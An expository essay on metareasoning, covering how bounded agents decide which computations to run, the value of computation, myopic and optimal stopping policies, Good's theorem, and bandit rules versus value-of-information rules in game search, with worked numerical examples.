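# How a Bounded Reasoner Chooses Which Computation to Run

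## Why a limited agent has to choose its computations

A bounded reasoner is an agent that lacks the time, memory or computing power to work out everything its beliefs imply. Every person and every computer is one. Such an agent can run only some of the computations that bear on a decision, and which ones it runs often determines what it does. Researchers call the study of how agents make this choice metareasoning, or the control of reasoning. The field draws on decision theory, economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence, and its mathematical work goes back to the late 1960s.

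Suppose a chess player has one minute left to choose a move, and a hundred lines of play (sequences of moves and replies) seem worth examining. Each line takes her six seconds, so she can examine only ten. She would learn little from a forced exchange whose end she can already foresee, and a line that begins with an obviously bad move will rarely change her mind. A line that might overturn her current favourite is a better use of six seconds. Similarly, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) argue in *Selecting Computations* that, for a given amount of exploration, a game-playing program chooses better moves if it explores the sequences whose outcomes help it to choose, and that exploring a predictable path to great depth is often a waste.

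### Object level and metalevel

By the end of her minute, the player has chosen a move. This is an object-level decision, meaning a choice of action in the world. She has also chosen which lines to look at, in what order, and when to stop looking. These are metalevel decisions, which determine which computations to run before acting and when to stop. *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) also uses chess to illustrate the distinction. Thinking about which opening to play is object-level reasoning, while deciding whether the opening deserves any thought is metalevel reasoning.

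Either an agent or its designer must choose which computations the agent runs, which is a metalevel choice. Classical game programs typically search in a fixed order to a fixed depth, without deliberating about what to search. Their designers made this choice in advance by picking one order and depth for every position the program would meet. *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (Horvitz, 1990) counts it as metareasoning both when an engineer works out a policy for computation in advance and when the agent reasons about its own reasoning at run time.

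The metalevel problem can also be much larger than the object-level one. The player is choosing one move out of thirty, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose which ten of a hundred lines to examine, and even more plans if what she finds in one line can affect which line she examines next. She could not compare them all in the minute she has.

### Why expected utility theory does not settle the matter

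The standard account of rational choice is expected utility theory. An agent lists its options. For each option *c* it takes every possible outcome *o*, multiplies the utility *U(o)* (a number for how much the agent wants that outcome) by the probability that *c* would lead to it, and adds up the results:

$$EU(c) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid c)\,U(o)$$

A rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. The formula for expected utility takes the probabilities and utilities as given, but for a bounded reasoner, working them out is most of the difficulty.

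The statistician Leonard Savage described a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi, and the philosopher Ian Hacking took up the example. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and pays $10 if the trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 7. Someone who has never computed that digit does not know it, but has nothing left to observe, because the definition of pi already fixes the answer and only the calculation is missing. Uncertainty about a fact that is already fixed by what one knows is called logical uncertainty. Tomorrow's weather is different, because even unlimited thought about one's present beliefs might not determine it.

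Standard probability theory does not allow such uncertainty. Its axioms give probability 1 to every logical truth, and an agent that is certain of some premises must be certain of everything that follows from them. So the probability that the digit is a 7 must be 1 or 0, and the ticket is worth either $10 or nothing. To comply with the theory, a person would have to compute the digit. Savage objected that this is wasteful whenever the computation costs more than the prize.

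A sensible person would probably give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth. The ticket then has an expected payout of $1, so it is a bad buy at $2. Now suppose that a computer will produce the digit for a fee. One time in ten the answer will be 7, and the person will buy the ticket and come out $8 ahead before the fee. Otherwise the person will keep the $2. The computation is therefore worth 80 cents before the answer is known, and it makes sense to pay for it if the fee is lower than that.

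The calculation is ordinary decision theory except for its first step, which uses a probability of one tenth where the axioms require 0 or 1. With the required value, running the program would be worth nothing, because no output could improve a belief that is already correct and certain. For an agent that meets this standard, every computation uses resources and gains nothing, so the theory implies that the agent should never compute anything. That is right for an agent that already knows all the consequences of its beliefs, but it doesn't help any other agent.

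Adding "compute the digit, then decide" to the list of options does not repair this, because the formula then needs a probability for each possible result of the computation, which is again the forbidden one tenth. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox. Hacking stresses that the problem is entirely general. The chess player has it too, because whether her position contains a forced checkmate in twelve moves follows from the rules and the placement of the pieces, both of which she knows.

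Even an agent with good probabilities may also need a long time to evaluate the formula, and the world changes in the meantime. Horvitz grants that solving a full decision model can yield optimal recommendations "in a timeless world", but he also considers a physician in intensive care who has to decide whether a patient has heart failure or low blood volume. In one of his models of such a patient, the constant that sets how fast delay does damage is ten times larger for heart failure than for low blood volume. How long it is worth thinking therefore depends on which condition the patient has, which is what the thinking is meant to find out.

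Faster machines would ease this problem but not remove it. Horvitz cites Gregory Cooper's result that inference in belief networks, the probabilistic models that such medical systems use, is NP-hard. In practice, this means no known method can solve every case without its running time growing explosively on the worst ones. Under time pressure, a crude rule that triggers an immediate response can have a higher expected utility than a careful analysis, even if the rule is often wrong, because the analysis finishes after the deadline.

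### Perfect, calculative and metalevel rationality

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) sets out the candidates for replacing the usual standard of rationality if that standard is out of reach. Its vocabulary has proved useful for distinguishing several meanings of "rational".

In the classical notion of perfect rationality, an agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility given the information it has received. The expectation uses the agent's own beliefs, so the agent need not be omniscient, but it must be able to choose without taking any time. Perfectly rational agents therefore do not exist outside trivial environments.

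Calculative rationality drops the demand for speed. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been rational when it began to deliberate. A chess program that searches the whole game tree meets this standard, though Russell and Subramanian note that it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Much of early artificial intelligence tried to build programs that were right in principle and then speed them up. Russell and Subramanian doubt that this strategy works, though they have no proof. A program designed to be right eventually may be a poor starting point for one that has to be good within a minute. They also describe a response from Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman, who proposed restricting the environment until the correct answer is quick to compute, so that calculative and perfect rationality coincide. This avoids the problem only when designers can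 choose the agent's environment.

For each decision, a metalevel rational agent finds the best combination of a sequence of computations and an action, under the constraint that the computations must select the action. A chess player, for example, can only choose a move that she could reach through analysis she has time for. Without this constraint, the best combination would be to play the perfect move without thinking at all.

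The "best" computation could mean the one with the best actual result or the one with the best expected result. Russell and Subramanian consider the first reading, under which the agent runs the search that ends up choosing the best move, out of all those that would finish before the time limit. A shallow search that finds the right move for bad reasons then counts as ideal. They admit that the agent's success would be in a sense accidental, since further deliberation might cause the program to abandon the move. The agent also couldn't follow this standard on purpose, because it would have to know the best move to know which search leads to it. Hay and colleagues instead use the *expected* improvement in the decision, which the agent can estimate before it runs the computation. An agent can at least try to follow this standard, but it requires probabilities for results that logic has already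 fixed, so anyone who adopts it has to explain where the one tenth in the pi example comes from.

Even on the second reading, an agent can seldom achieve full metalevel rationality. Choosing computations takes computation, and as the 17 trillion selections of ten lines suggest, the choice can be harder than the decision it serves. If the agent must also choose how to choose its computations, that choice takes computation too, and so on at each higher level. This is the regress problem. Russell and Subramanian respond by optimising whole programs instead of single decisions. They define bounded optimality as the property of being the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment.

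### Where the idea came from

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon objected to the assumption of unlimited computation. He argued that real decision makers satisfice, meaning that they deliberate until they find an option that meets a preset aspiration level, then stop. This is a plausible description of people and firms, but it offers little guidance on how to deliberate. A chess player can use an aspiration level to decide when to stop looking, but not which line to look at next, and someone still has to set the level. Researchers calculated optimal levels for certain problems, but Russell and Subramanian judge that no general prescriptive framework came out of the work.

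Two proposals in 1968 went beyond satisficing by calculating the value of a computation. Two years earlier, Ronald Howard had developed information value theory, which values an observation by how much it can be expected to improve a later decision. A company might use it to decide whether to pay for a market survey. According to Hay and colleagues, James Matheson applied the idea to computations, so that working through part of a decision model could be valued in the same way as a survey. The statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control search in chess. In 1971 Good named the ideal Type II rationality and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". He called ordinary expected utility maximisation, which ignores deliberation costs, Type I. Russell and Subramanian treat Type II rationality and metalevel rationality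 as the same thing. They add that Good's procedure for chess was simple and nearly practical, but far from optimal.

Artificial intelligence researchers made little use of decision theory for well over a decade. Many of the field's founders regarded it as a gold standard for agents with ample resources but too complex for any others, so they turned to logic and rules of thumb. Horvitz, who came to the subject from medical computing, objected that satisficing systems may fall well short of the utility that a more careful analysis could reach, and that this loss matters for a patient in intensive care. He proposed keeping decision theory and applying it to the reasoning process as well.

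In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz considers cases where a complete analysis is impossible and weighs the benefit of more computation against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result. This comparison requires usable partial results, but most algorithms of the time returned nothing useful if interrupted. Horvitz therefore developed what he called flexible methods, whose answers improve as they run. One of them keeps a lower and an upper bound on a probability and narrows the gap with further computation, so a physician or a program can act on the interval at any point. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), he and his colleagues defined the expected value of computation and used it in Protos, a program that decides when to stop inferring and recommend a treatment.

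In work published between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated the metalevel as a sequence of decisions, with an explicit model of what each computation might return. They applied this approach to search in the board game Othello, with results that Hay and colleagues call encouraging. Russell and Subramanian wrote that methods of this kind are useful and approximate metalevel rationality, but that there is no reason to suppose the approximations are optimal in any sense.

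That verdict leaves three questions open. The most direct is which computation to run, and when to run none. The chess player needs to estimate how six more seconds on a line would affect her choice of move, and she has to do so quickly enough to leave time for the line itself.

The agent also has to decide what it can conclude from a computation's output. If a chess player has examined ten lines out of a hundred and they make a knight move look strong, she still has to decide whether that justifies playing the move or only believing that it has survived ten tests. The pi case raises a smaller version of the same problem, because a program that prints a 7 may contain a bug, and the person who ran it has to decide how much to rely on the result.

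The last question is what justifies the answers to the other two. The player chooses to examine one line before another based on an estimate, which she got from earlier, cruder thinking that she did not check. To defend her choice, we have to explain why she was right to trust that thinking and to stop checking where she did.

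## What one more computation is worth

To use her last minute well, the chess player needs to know how much six more seconds on a line would improve her choice of move. Hay and colleagues treat her thinking as a decision problem of its own, in which the actions are computations and the quality of the move she finally chooses is a payoff received only at the end.

### The metalevel decision problem

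The agent must choose among options 1 to *k*, whose utilities $U_1, \ldots, U_k$ it does not know. It can run computations, and for each one it has probabilities for the possible results and for how those results relate to the utilities. In a game program, one computation might simulate a game by playing random moves from a position to the end and recording who won.

These probabilities can also cover logical uncertainty. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) uses probabilities to describe what a limited algorithm does not know, and the underlying problem need not be random. The digit of pi fits this description, and the one-tenth probability is an input to the model.

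Hay and colleagues build the rest as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of choices with uncertain results:

- A state *s* is the record of results so far, $\langle e_1, \ldots, e_n \rangle$. It starts empty.
- In each state the agent either runs one of the available computations or stops.
- Running a computation costs *c*, which is greater than zero, and adds a result to the record. The earlier results determine how probable each new result is.
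- Stopping ends the process. The agent takes the option that looks best given the record, and its payoff is that option's expected utility.

If $\mu_i(s)$ is the expected utility of option *i* given the record *s*, the payoff for stopping is $\max_i \mu_i(s)$. A policy is a rule that picks a computation, or stopping, for every possible record. If the agent follows policy π and runs *N* computations before it stops with record $S_N$, the policy's value is

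$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\right]$$

The agent's reward is its own estimate of the chosen option's value rather than the option's actual value. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning to select computations* that the two have the same expectation if the agent's model is unbiased, and that the estimate varies less. If the model is biased, an agent can follow the policy that is optimal according to its model and still choose badly.

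The constant cost is also a simplification, as Hay and colleagues acknowledge. One fixed *c* cannot represent Horvitz's physician, for whom the harm from delay depends on the diagnosis, or the chess player, who incurs no penalty for each line she examines until her minute runs out. To model a deadline, one can add the time already used to the state. Tuisov works out both this fixed-budget version and the version with a cost per computation, and adds a third for exact search, in which the agent may stop only once it has proved that its answer is best and tries to do so with as little computation as possible. Under a budget, an agent that runs one computation gives up whatever else it could have done with the time. Picking the computation with the most value per second is a natural shortcut that Tuisov warns is not optimal in general.

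### Full and myopic value

The value of computation (VOC) is the expected improvement in the final decision from running a computation, minus its cost. Suppose the agent has record *s* and is considering a computation *q*, which would turn the record into some longer record *s′*. In its full form,

$$VOC(q \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}(s')\right] - c - \max_i \mu_i(s)$$

Here $V^{*}(s')$ is the value of continuing optimally from $s'$, including the cost of any later computations. The last term is what the agent would get by stopping now. An optimal agent runs the computation with the highest VOC and stops when no computation has a VOC above zero.

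Liu (1999), *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises a chapter from a 1991 book by Russell and Wefald. In Liu's account, Russell and Wefald start from the difference between the utility of the agent's situation after a computation and the utility of the action it currently prefers. They then separate out the utility lost to delay, assuming that this loss depends only on how long the computation takes and not on which action the agent chooses.

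Calculating $V^*$ is the hard part. It satisfies what is known as a Bellman equation:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max\left\{\max_i \mu_i(s),\; \max_q \left(\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}(s')\right] - c\right)\right\}$$

The value of each record depends on the values of all the records that could follow it. Tuisov remarks that solving such equations is generally as hard as solving the original search problem, in which case the agent gains nothing by solving them.

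The usual way out is to pretend that the next computation will be the last. The agent then replaces $V^{*}(s')$ with the payoff for stopping at *s′*:

$$VOC_1(q \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i(s')\right] - c - \max_i \mu_i(s)$$

This is the myopic value of computation, and an agent that always acts on it follows the myopic policy. Russell and Wefald used the same assumption to value steps in a game search in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, but showed that it is untenable in general.

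A computation can have positive myopic value only if its result could change the reasoner's choice. If the current favourite would remain the favourite whatever the result, its expected utility after the computation equals, on average, its expected utility now, so the computation's myopic value is −*c*. This matches the player's reluctance to spend six seconds on a forced exchange whose end she can foresee. The formula also creates a problem, because it may take more than one computation to change the reasoner's choice.

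### A case with numbers

Suppose one option is worth 0.5 for certain. The other is worth its success rate, which could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Each simulation of the uncertain option returns a success or a failure, with the chance of success equal to the unknown rate. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the expected success rate is

$$\mu = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

Before any simulation this is 1/2, so the two options are tied and the agent can expect 1/2 from either. Now it considers running one simulation. With probability 1/2 it sees a success, the estimate rises to 2/3, and it takes the uncertain option. With probability 1/2 it sees a failure, the estimate falls to 1/3, and it takes the safe option for 1/2. The expected value of the choice is now

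$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{7}{12} \approx 0.583$$

The simulation improves the decision by 1/12, or about 0.083. If the penalty for running it is 0.01, its myopic value is about 0.073, so even a myopic agent will run it.

If the simulation succeeds, another one would move the estimate from 2/3 up to 3/4 or back down to 1/2. Neither result would make the safe option strictly better, so the myopic value of another simulation is −0.01 and the myopic agent stops. It also stops after a failure, because another simulation could at best bring the estimate level with the safe option. Its expected payoff, after subtracting 0.01 for the one simulation it runs, is about 0.573.

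The optimal agent continues. Working backwards through the Bellman equation shows that, in this case, it should simulate until the successes and failures differ by two, or until it has run five simulations. It runs the second simulation because the result might be a tie, which happens one time in three. In a tie, a third simulation improves the decision by 0.05, and 0.01 is deducted for running it, so continuing is worth at least 0.04 more than stopping there. A one-third chance of gaining 0.04 is worth about 0.013, slightly more than the 0.01 deducted for the second simulation.

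On average, the optimal agent runs 2.8 simulations and earns a net payoff of about 0.577, only about 0.003 more than the myopic agent. The gap can be much larger if the safe option is worth 0.7. A single success then raises the estimate for the uncertain option only to 2/3, so no single simulation can change the choice, and the myopic agent takes the safe option without simulating, however little a simulation would subtract from its payoff. Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 3/4, so an agent could simulate once, then again only if the first simulation succeeds. This plan produces two successes a third of the time and gains 0.05 when it does, which improves the decision by about 0.017 on average. If each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the payoff, the plan loses 0.015 on average to simulation, which is most of the improvement. If each subtracts 0.001, the improvement is about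 eleven times the loss.

According to Callaway and colleagues, the myopic rule is optimal if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Otherwise, it leads to too little deliberation. Their example is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that is then hit would do great harm, so one reassuring simulation may not justify leaving people where they are, though several might.

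They also measured the loss on a stopping problem, in which an agent pays for noisy evidence and then predicts a yes-or-no outcome, earning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. A policy they trained on the problem earned 6.8% to 35.8% more than the myopic policy at every cost for which the optimal policy made more than one observation. So the myopic policy's shortfall can be substantial even when the only decision is when to stop.

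### How long an optimal agent computes

A myopic agent can stop too early, but it never computes when an optimal agent would stop. Hay and colleagues prove this for every problem of this kind. If running one computation and then stopping is better than stopping now, the optimal agent's best plan is at least as good as that one, so the optimal agent would not stop now either.

The converse needs a stronger premise. If a myopic agent would stop now and at every record that could follow, then an optimal agent stops now too. In any plan with more computations, the last one isn't worth running, so the agent loses nothing by dropping it. The same argument then applies to the one before it, and so on until only the plan of stopping now is left.

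Together with a little algebra, this yields a ceiling on the number of simulations. Suppose the safe option is worth λ. One more simulation helps most when the two options are exactly tied, and in a tie after *n* simulations it improves the decision by λ(1 − λ)/(*n* + 3). The improvement shrinks as *n* grows, because each new result moves an estimate based on many earlier ones only slightly. Once it is no larger than *c*, no single simulation can be worth running, and since *n* never goes down, this remains true at every later record. The optimal agent therefore runs at most

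$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{c} - 3$$

simulations. With λ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.01, this is 0.25/0.01 − 3 = 22. At a cost of 1/12 or more the formula gives zero or less, so the agent should choose without simulating at all, which agrees with the value of 1/12 for the first simulation.

The true maximum here is five, so 22 is a loose limit, but it gives the backward calculation a last step to start from. With at most 22 simulations, there are only 276 possible combinations of successes and failures, which a computer can work through immediately. According to Hay and colleagues, the time this takes grows with the square of 1/*c*. They recommend the exact calculation when each simulation takes a lot of computation or the decision is critical.

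Another of their results limits the average number of computations, and it holds for any set of options and computations. Its upper limit uses the value of perfect information, which is how much the agent would gain if it learned every option's utility exactly before choosing:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \leq \frac{1}{c}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i U_i\right] - \max_i \mu_i(s)\right)$$

An optimal agent could always stop at once, so its computations must on average improve its decision by at least the amount deducted for running them. No amount of computation can improve the decision by more than perfect information would. In the case with a safe option worth 0.5, an agent that knew the uncertain option's success rate would choose that option whenever the rate exceeded 0.5. This happens half the time, and the option is then worth 0.75 on average. Taking the safe option otherwise, the agent could expect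 0.625, which is 0.125 more than it could expect without any information about the rate. With 0.01 deducted per simulation, the optimal agent therefore runs at most 12.5 simulations on average.

Callaway and colleagues use the same quantity to bound the value of a computation. If more computation improves decisions on average, the improvement from computing optimally lies between the improvement from a single computation and the value of perfect information. In the worked case, these bounds are 0.083 and 0.125, and the optimal agent improves its decision by about 0.105 before costs.

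The number of simulations can be limited on average without being limited in every run. Hay and colleagues show this by changing what the agent believes about the uncertain option. The safe option is again worth 0.5, but the success rate is now either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so after *s* successes and *f* failures the odds are $2^{s-f}$ to 1. If each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.005, the optimal agent continues until it has seen two more successes than failures, or two more failures than successes.

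If the first two results cancel out, the agent believes exactly what it believed at the start, so the next simulation is worth as much as the first was. Two results cancel with probability 4/9 (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, apparently a slip). The agent runs 3.6 simulations on average, but there is no upper limit on how many it might run. In the earlier case there is a limit, because a tie after twenty simulations is strong evidence that the success rate is close to 0.5, and then the choice hardly matters.

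An optimal agent can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. In this example, knowing the success rate exactly would be worth about 0.083 at the start, which is less than the cost of 17 simulations, yet roughly one run in 650 goes that far. Stopping would not recover the cost of earlier simulations, so at each tie the agent compares only the cost of the next simulations with their benefit, and the benefit is larger. The chance of continuing forever is zero, because a policy with an infinite expected number of computations would have an infinitely negative value.

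### An option that needs no examining

So far there has been only one thing to compute. When there are several, the agent also has to decide which to compute first. Hay and colleagues construct an example with three options in which the agent cannot decide this by scoring each option separately on how uncertain or how promising it is.

An agent chooses among three options. The wild option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the steady option is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case. The third is a fallback whose value the agent knows. The agent can find out exactly what the wild option, the steady option, or both are worth, and each value it finds out subtracts 0.2 from what it ends up with.

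Suppose the fallback is worth 0. Without computing, the agent takes the steady option, which is worth 1 on average. If it examines the wild option first, half the time it finds 1.5 and takes it. Otherwise it takes the steady option, still worth 1 on average. Examining the steady option as well isn't worthwhile in either case. The agent therefore averages 1.25, or 1.05 after subtracting 0.2 for the examination. If it examines the steady option first and finds 1.75, it takes that. If it finds 0.25, it should examine the wild option too, which leaves it with 0.675 on average after subtracting 0.2 for this second examination. Starting with the steady option is therefore worth 1.0125 on average, after also subtracting 0.2 for the first examination.

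Now raise the fallback to 1 and leave everything else as it was.

| Value of the fallback | Choose now | Examine the wild option first | Examine the steady option first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.0125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1375 | 1.2 |

The agent should now examine the steady option first, although neither uncertain option has changed. With a fallback of 0, bad news about the steady option would not by itself change the agent's choice, because 0.25 is still better than 0. With a fallback of 1, the same news lets the agent switch to the fallback, which is worth much more. The steady option becomes the better one to examine first when the fallback rises above 0.4, and above 1.35 the agent should take the fallback without examining anything.

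A rule that scored each option only on its own results and always examined the one with the highest score would start with the same option in both rows of the table. Such rules are optimal for some bandit problems, in which every trial is a real action with a payoff, but they can't be optimal here. The chess player's reasons for examining a sacrifice also depend on how good her quiet moves are, including one she already understands completely.

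The two formulas for VOC also give different values in this example. With a fallback of 0, examining the steady option has a myopic value of −0.2, because no single result would change the choice. Its full value is 0.0125, all of which comes from what the agent could do next.

The influence of a known option has a limit. Hay and colleagues prove that if computing is worthwhile at any fallback value, it is worthwhile when the fallback equals the estimated value of the best other option, which is 1 in the example. They also prove that the fallback values for which computing is worthwhile form a single unbroken range. A fallback can stop the agent from computing by being far better than everything else or, in some problems, far worse.

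### Why a free computation cannot lower expected value

In all these cases, the only reason not to compute was the cost, *c*. If *c* were zero, the myopic value of a computation could never be negative. This follows from what is usually called Good's theorem, a result about evidence that Savage and Good each proved. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in unpublished notes from the 1920s.

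Suppose an agent can choose among its options now, or first learn for free which of several results *k* is true. If it chooses now, it has to pick one option *a* for all the results together. If it learns first, it can pick the best option for each result. Good's theorem is the inequality

$$\sum_k P(k)\,\max_a EU(a \mid k) \;\geq\; \max_a \sum_k P(k)\,EU(a \mid k)$$

*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, compares this to a government that wants to maximise total income and can set one tax regime for the whole country or a different one for each state. If it gives each state the regime that raises the most income there, no state yields less than under a single regime, so the total cannot be lower. The total is higher if the best regime differs between states. Similarly, a free result has positive value if it might change the choice, and zero value otherwise.

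Ahmed and Salow stress that the benefit is only in expectation. A free tip on a horse race may mislead a bettor, but it cannot lower the expected value of her bet, as she estimates it before hearing the tip.

Good's proof assumes that the agent learns some proposition for certain and updates its beliefs on it by the standard rule, conditionalisation. Thinking often works less neatly, because an agent may come out of it more confident of something without having learned any definite new fact. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to uncertain evidence. Skyrms goes further and covers pure thought, as long as the agent meets a requirement that he calls condition M:

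$$P(q \mid P_{\text{final}} = p^{*}) = p^{*}(q)$$

If the agent supposes that it will end up with certain probabilities, it should adopt those probabilities under that supposition. An agent that does this regards the coming change in its beliefs as learning.

The $2 ticket that pays $10 if a digit of pi is a 7 shows what the condition does. Suppose the buyer gives a 7 a probability of one tenth and can run an imperfect program. She expects it to leave her 82% confident of a 7 one time in ten and 2% confident otherwise, and she considers both levels of confidence justified. The program is worth 62 cents to her, compared with 80 cents for a flawless one. Now suppose she expects another program to leave her 82% confident of a 7 whatever the digit is. After running it she would always buy the ticket, at an expected loss of $1 by her present estimate, so she should refuse to run it even for free.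 Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless and arranges not to hear it.

Condition M concerns only what the agent now thinks of its future beliefs. A buyer who wrongly trusts a bad program can therefore satisfy the condition, and the theorem then implies that running the program is a good idea.

Tuisov proves the version for computations directly. After a computation finishes, the agent can still ignore the result and make the choice it would have made before. That choice is as good on average as it was before the computation, so choosing again with the result is at least as good on average. The proof relies on Tuisov's definition of the problem, which assumes that a computation matters only through its effect on the final decision and its cost.

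The assumption is easy to violate. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is dry and so uses it up before it is needed. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who could look up the villain of a crime novel before deciding whether to read it. Knowing the answer would spoil the book, so the reader is right to turn down the free information. The assumption can also fail when someone has predicted whether the agent will stop to think and has set the payoffs accordingly. Even where it holds, the agent must be able to count on itself to use the result properly. Skyrms's "compulsive loser" cannot, because it always picks the worst option after learning the facts.

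Ahmed and Salow count something as free only if it takes no time and forgoes no opportunities, as well as costing no money. By that standard, a chess player with ten lines left to examine can't examine any of them for free.

The theorem also doesn't justify always taking the next free computation. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always put off its decision to get more free information. Each time, waiting for one more piece seems at least as good as choosing now, so the agent never acts and never receives the payoff of any option. The theorem compares choosing now with choosing after one more result, but this agent never chooses. In the model of Hay and colleagues, the positive cost of computation prevents this, because computing forever would have infinite cost. For an agent without such a cost, Skyrms argues that one has to evaluate whole strategies of deliberation instead of single steps.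 He suggests a time limit, with a default choice if the agent is still undecided when time runs out.

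## Rules that approximate the best choice, and how they perform

With one safe option and one uncertain option, an agent could find its optimal policy by working through at most 276 records of successes and failures. With 25 uncertain options, each of which could have any of those 276 records, there are about 10<sup>61</sup> combinations, too many for any computer to work through. Agents therefore use rules that need less computation because they leave out part of the full calculation.

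### Looking at one option at a time

The myopic policy considers only the next computation. Hay and colleagues propose the blinkered policy, which considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same option. For each option *i*, the agent supposes that it will think only about *i* from now on. It replaces all the other options with a single safe one, worth as much as the best of them currently seems to be worth:

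$$\lambda_i = \max_{j \neq i} \mu_j(s)$$

This leaves a problem with one uncertain option and one safe option, which is small enough to solve exactly. The agent solves one such problem per option and runs the computation with the highest value. It then repeats this with the new record, so it can switch options at the next step.

When the safe option is worth 0.7, the myopic agent never simulates, but a blinkered agent does if each simulation costs 0.001, because it considers looking for two successes in a row. The blinkered policy is optimal when only one option is uncertain. When several are, the value it gives a computation lies between the myopic value and the full value. The policy also takes little computation to prepare, because the agent can solve the small problem in advance for a range of values of λ (Hay and colleagues used 129) and reuse the answers for every option.

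The blinkered policy ignores plans to examine more than one option. Suppose a chess player's favourite move is worth 0.4 or 1.6 and her second choice is worth 0 or 0.8, with equal probability in each case. She can find out exactly what a move is worth, but each move she examines reduces her payoff by 0.02. Examining only one move can't improve her choice, because the favourite is worth at least the second move's average of 0.4, and the second move is worth at most 0.8, which is less than the favourite's average of 1. A player following the policy therefore plays the favourite without examining either move, and expects 1. If she instead examined the favourite and then, if it was worth 0.4, the second move, she would expect 1.07 after the deductions.

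The blinkered policy also requires each computation to provide information about only one option. This condition often fails in chess, where a discovery about a weak pawn can change the estimated value of several moves.

Hay and colleagues tested the blinkered policy on a choice among 25 options with unknown success rates, varying the penalty per simulation over a wide range. They scored each policy by how far its chosen option fell short of the best one, plus the total penalty for its simulations. The blinkered policy did significantly better than every other policy they tried. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

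### Why a bandit rule answers a different question

Among the losing policies were versions of UCB1, a well-known rule for bandit problems, such as a gambler's repeated choice among slot machines with unknown payout rates. If option *i* has had $n_i$ of the *n* trials so far, with average result $\bar{X}_i$, UCB1 next tries the option with the highest value of

$$\bar{X}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

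The square-root term gives a bonus to options with few trials. The gambler needs to explore a little, but each play on a bad machine costs her money, so she should soon return to the machine that pays best.

Simulating a bad move loses no real games and takes about as long as simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues conclude that bandit rules simulate options with low estimates too rarely. These rules also don't specify when to stop, because they are meant for an endless series of trials. Even when Hay and colleagues added a good stopping rule to UCB1, its choice of what to simulate was still not ideal.

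For problems where the agent has no prior probabilities, they propose a rule based on the value of information. More simulations of the favourite, α, can change the choice only if its average falls below that of the runner-up, β. More simulations of any other option *i* can change the choice only if its average rises above the favourite's. For results between 0 and 1, the rule puts these upper limits on the value of *N* more simulations:

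$$\text{favourite: } \frac{2N\bar{X}_\beta}{n_\alpha}\, e^{-\varphi(\bar{X}_\alpha - \bar{X}_\beta)^2 n_\alpha} \qquad \text{option } i\text{: } \frac{2N(1-\bar{X}_\alpha)}{n_i}\, e^{-\varphi(\bar{X}_\alpha - \bar{X}_i)^2 n_i}$$

Here φ is about 1.37. The exponential, with the factor of 2, bounds the probability that the order of the options will change. The rest of the expression bounds how much the agent could gain from the change. The agent simulates the option with the highest bound, and stops if the highest bound per simulation is below the cost of a simulation.

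Suppose the favourite has averaged 0.7 over 900 simulations and its only rival has averaged 0.4 over 100. UCB1 scores them at 0.82 and 0.77, so an agent following it would simulate the favourite again. The upper limit on the value of information per simulation is about 2.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> for the rival and less than 10<sup>−50</sup> for the favourite. The agent should probably stop simulating and choose the favourite, but if it does continue, it should simulate the rival.

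These are upper limits rather than estimates, so the option with the highest limit may not be the most valuable one to simulate. Hay and colleagues still found that the rule did considerably better than UCB1. They tested both on 10,000 random problems with 25 options each, giving every rule a fixed budget of between 200 and 2,000 simulations, and UCB1 did worse at every budget. Every rule had to use its whole budget, so better decisions about when to stop can't explain the difference.

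Game programs extend UCB1 to whole trees of moves. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program repeatedly follows a path through the tree of positions it has built and simulates a random game from there. UCT, the standard rule for choosing the path, applies UCB1 at each position along it. Tuisov shows how to get from the myopic VOC to UCT in two steps. The value of a simulation should depend on how it might change the move the program actually plays. The first step instead uses which move looks best at each position along the path. The second replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each move's value. The resulting rule takes little computation, but it leaves out how likely a discovery deep in the tree is to affect the move at the top, and how much the program would gain if it did.

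Hay and colleagues tested a partial replacement for UCT in Pachi, a strong Go program, on a 9×9 board. Their version used the value-of-information rule at the root of the search tree, where the program chooses its next move. It kept UCT at every position below the root because they had no better proposal for those positions, where simulations serve to estimate how good a position is rather than to choose a move. With 10,000 simulations per move, the hybrid won 64% of 1,000 games against ordinary UCT.

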